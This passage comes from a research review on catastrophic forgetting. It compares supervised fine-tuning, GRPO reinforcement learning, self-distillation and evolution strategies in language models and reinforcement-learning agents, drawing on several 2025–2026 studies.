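| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

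Gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. In the first, the supervised model learned as much as the GRPO model and retained slightly more. In the second, GRPO learned more and forgot a similar amount. In the small model, GRPO retained more on both tasks, but it learned more on the knowledge task and less on instructions. Reward-based training therefore still has some advantage here, but a far smaller one than it appeared to have under the original settings.

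Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, using answers from the starting model. It reduced forgetting, but the model didn't learn the new task as well, even with more passes through the data. A likely reason Joshi and colleagues got a different result is that they cut the batch size from 128 to 16 in three of the four cases, which gives eight times as many updates per pass. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also reports that low learning rates reduce forgetting but need many more steps, and that replaying pretraining data allows faster training without much loss.

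Joshi and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers with guidance from a copy that has seen the example solution. When both methods were tuned for learning and retention, they did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. Self-distillation still did better on legal questions, the hardest of the three tasks, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, compared with a gain of 23.3 and a loss of 9.9 for supervised fine-tuning. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates.

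The cause of the remaining forgetting is unclear. How far the weights moved did not predict which settings would cause severe forgetting. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required written responses, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. This resembles the earlier experiments in which a model kept facts but lost the ability to produce them, though the two kinds of test also measured different skills.

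### Where reward-based training does forget

Average scores can hide severe forgetting. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL models, which process pictures and text, on one subject at a time. Average scores on other tests stayed about the same because gains in reasoning offset losses in skills such as counting objects, but individual scores fell by as much as 67 per cent. Penalizing the models for diverging from the reference model did not prevent these large drops. Forgetting was already small in the four text-only models they tested, so this result contradicts the earlier studies less directly than it may seem.

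The difference may come from how unfamiliar the new task is. Kumar and colleagues also trained a small network on pictures of clothing and then used GRPO to teach it whether digits were even or odd. Its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7 to 16.7 per cent. Shenfeld and colleagues had used almost the same tasks and found much milder forgetting under reinforcement learning, but their network had already seen some of the digit task during pretraining. Chen and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation, because reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new answers were far from anything the model already produced.

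Training on several tasks in sequence also causes some forgetting. In *CARE-RL* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned to follow instructions, then to chat, then to solve math problems. Its instruction-following score fell from 38.6 after the first stage to 36.7 at the end, and its chat score fell from 43.4 to 42.1. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found more severe forgetting when chat came before math. The order matters less if the rewards are compatible. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) warns of conflict when one stage rewards short answers and another rewards detailed reasoning for similar prompts.

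*GLM-5* (2026) describes the same problem in a large model, a cumulative loss of earlier skills over several stages of reinforcement learning. The model's developers added a final stage in which it learns from saved copies of itself that still have those skills.

Outside language models, an agent that learns from its own recent behaviour often still forgets earlier skills. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four ways of parking a car, with 500,000 training steps for each. PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, lost earlier skills after the task changed. SAC, which also learns from stored experience, kept them as long as its store held enough examples of the old tasks. This is the opposite of the pattern in language models, where training on fresh answers led to less forgetting.

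Pretraining probably explains much of the contrast. A large pretrained model can often already solve a new task some of the time, so reward only has to make its successful responses more common, whereas an agent that starts from random weights has to learn the behaviour from scratch. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) supports this explanation with robot-control models that forgot little over a sequence of tasks. Their training combined a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on the model's own behaviour, and LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Removing any one of the three led to catastrophic forgetting.

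### Evolution as an alternative

Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, compared PPO and several variants with methods that search for good weights by random variation. Evolution strategies keep one network, test many slightly altered copies and move the weights by

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the random change in copy $i$ and $F_i$ is the total reward that the copy earned. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of the best networks and alters them to produce new ones.

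Nisioti and colleagues trained networks with a few hundred to more than a million parameters on either 20 different tasks or two tasks that alternated ten times, without signalling when the task changed. They scored each method by its performance just after learning each task, minus the amount it later lost. Evolution strategies were clearly better than every reinforcement learning method in 8 of 18 settings. No reinforcement learning method clearly beat both evolutionary methods (evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm) in any setting. The genetic algorithm was often the best at learning new tasks, but it always forgot more than evolution strategies did. Variants of PPO designed to keep networks plastic often forgot more than PPO itself.

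The proposed explanation is that evolution strategies favour solutions that still work after random changes to the weights. Such a solution lies in a broad region of good weights, which is more likely to overlap with the region for the next task. In the two-weight network, this would mean moving from task A's solution to the point that also solves task B. Methods whose regions overlapped more had better trade-offs, but this is only a correlation.

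Evolution strategies failed on two of the control tasks when their actions were reversed. After the switch, nearly all the altered copies earned the same reward, so the method had no signal to learn from and kept its solution to the first version of the task. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group is wrong. Evolution strategies also performed worse than reinforcement learning on a simulated running robot, even without task changes. Nisioti and colleagues did not test language models, and they say existing studies are inconclusive about whether evolution strategies make those models forget less.
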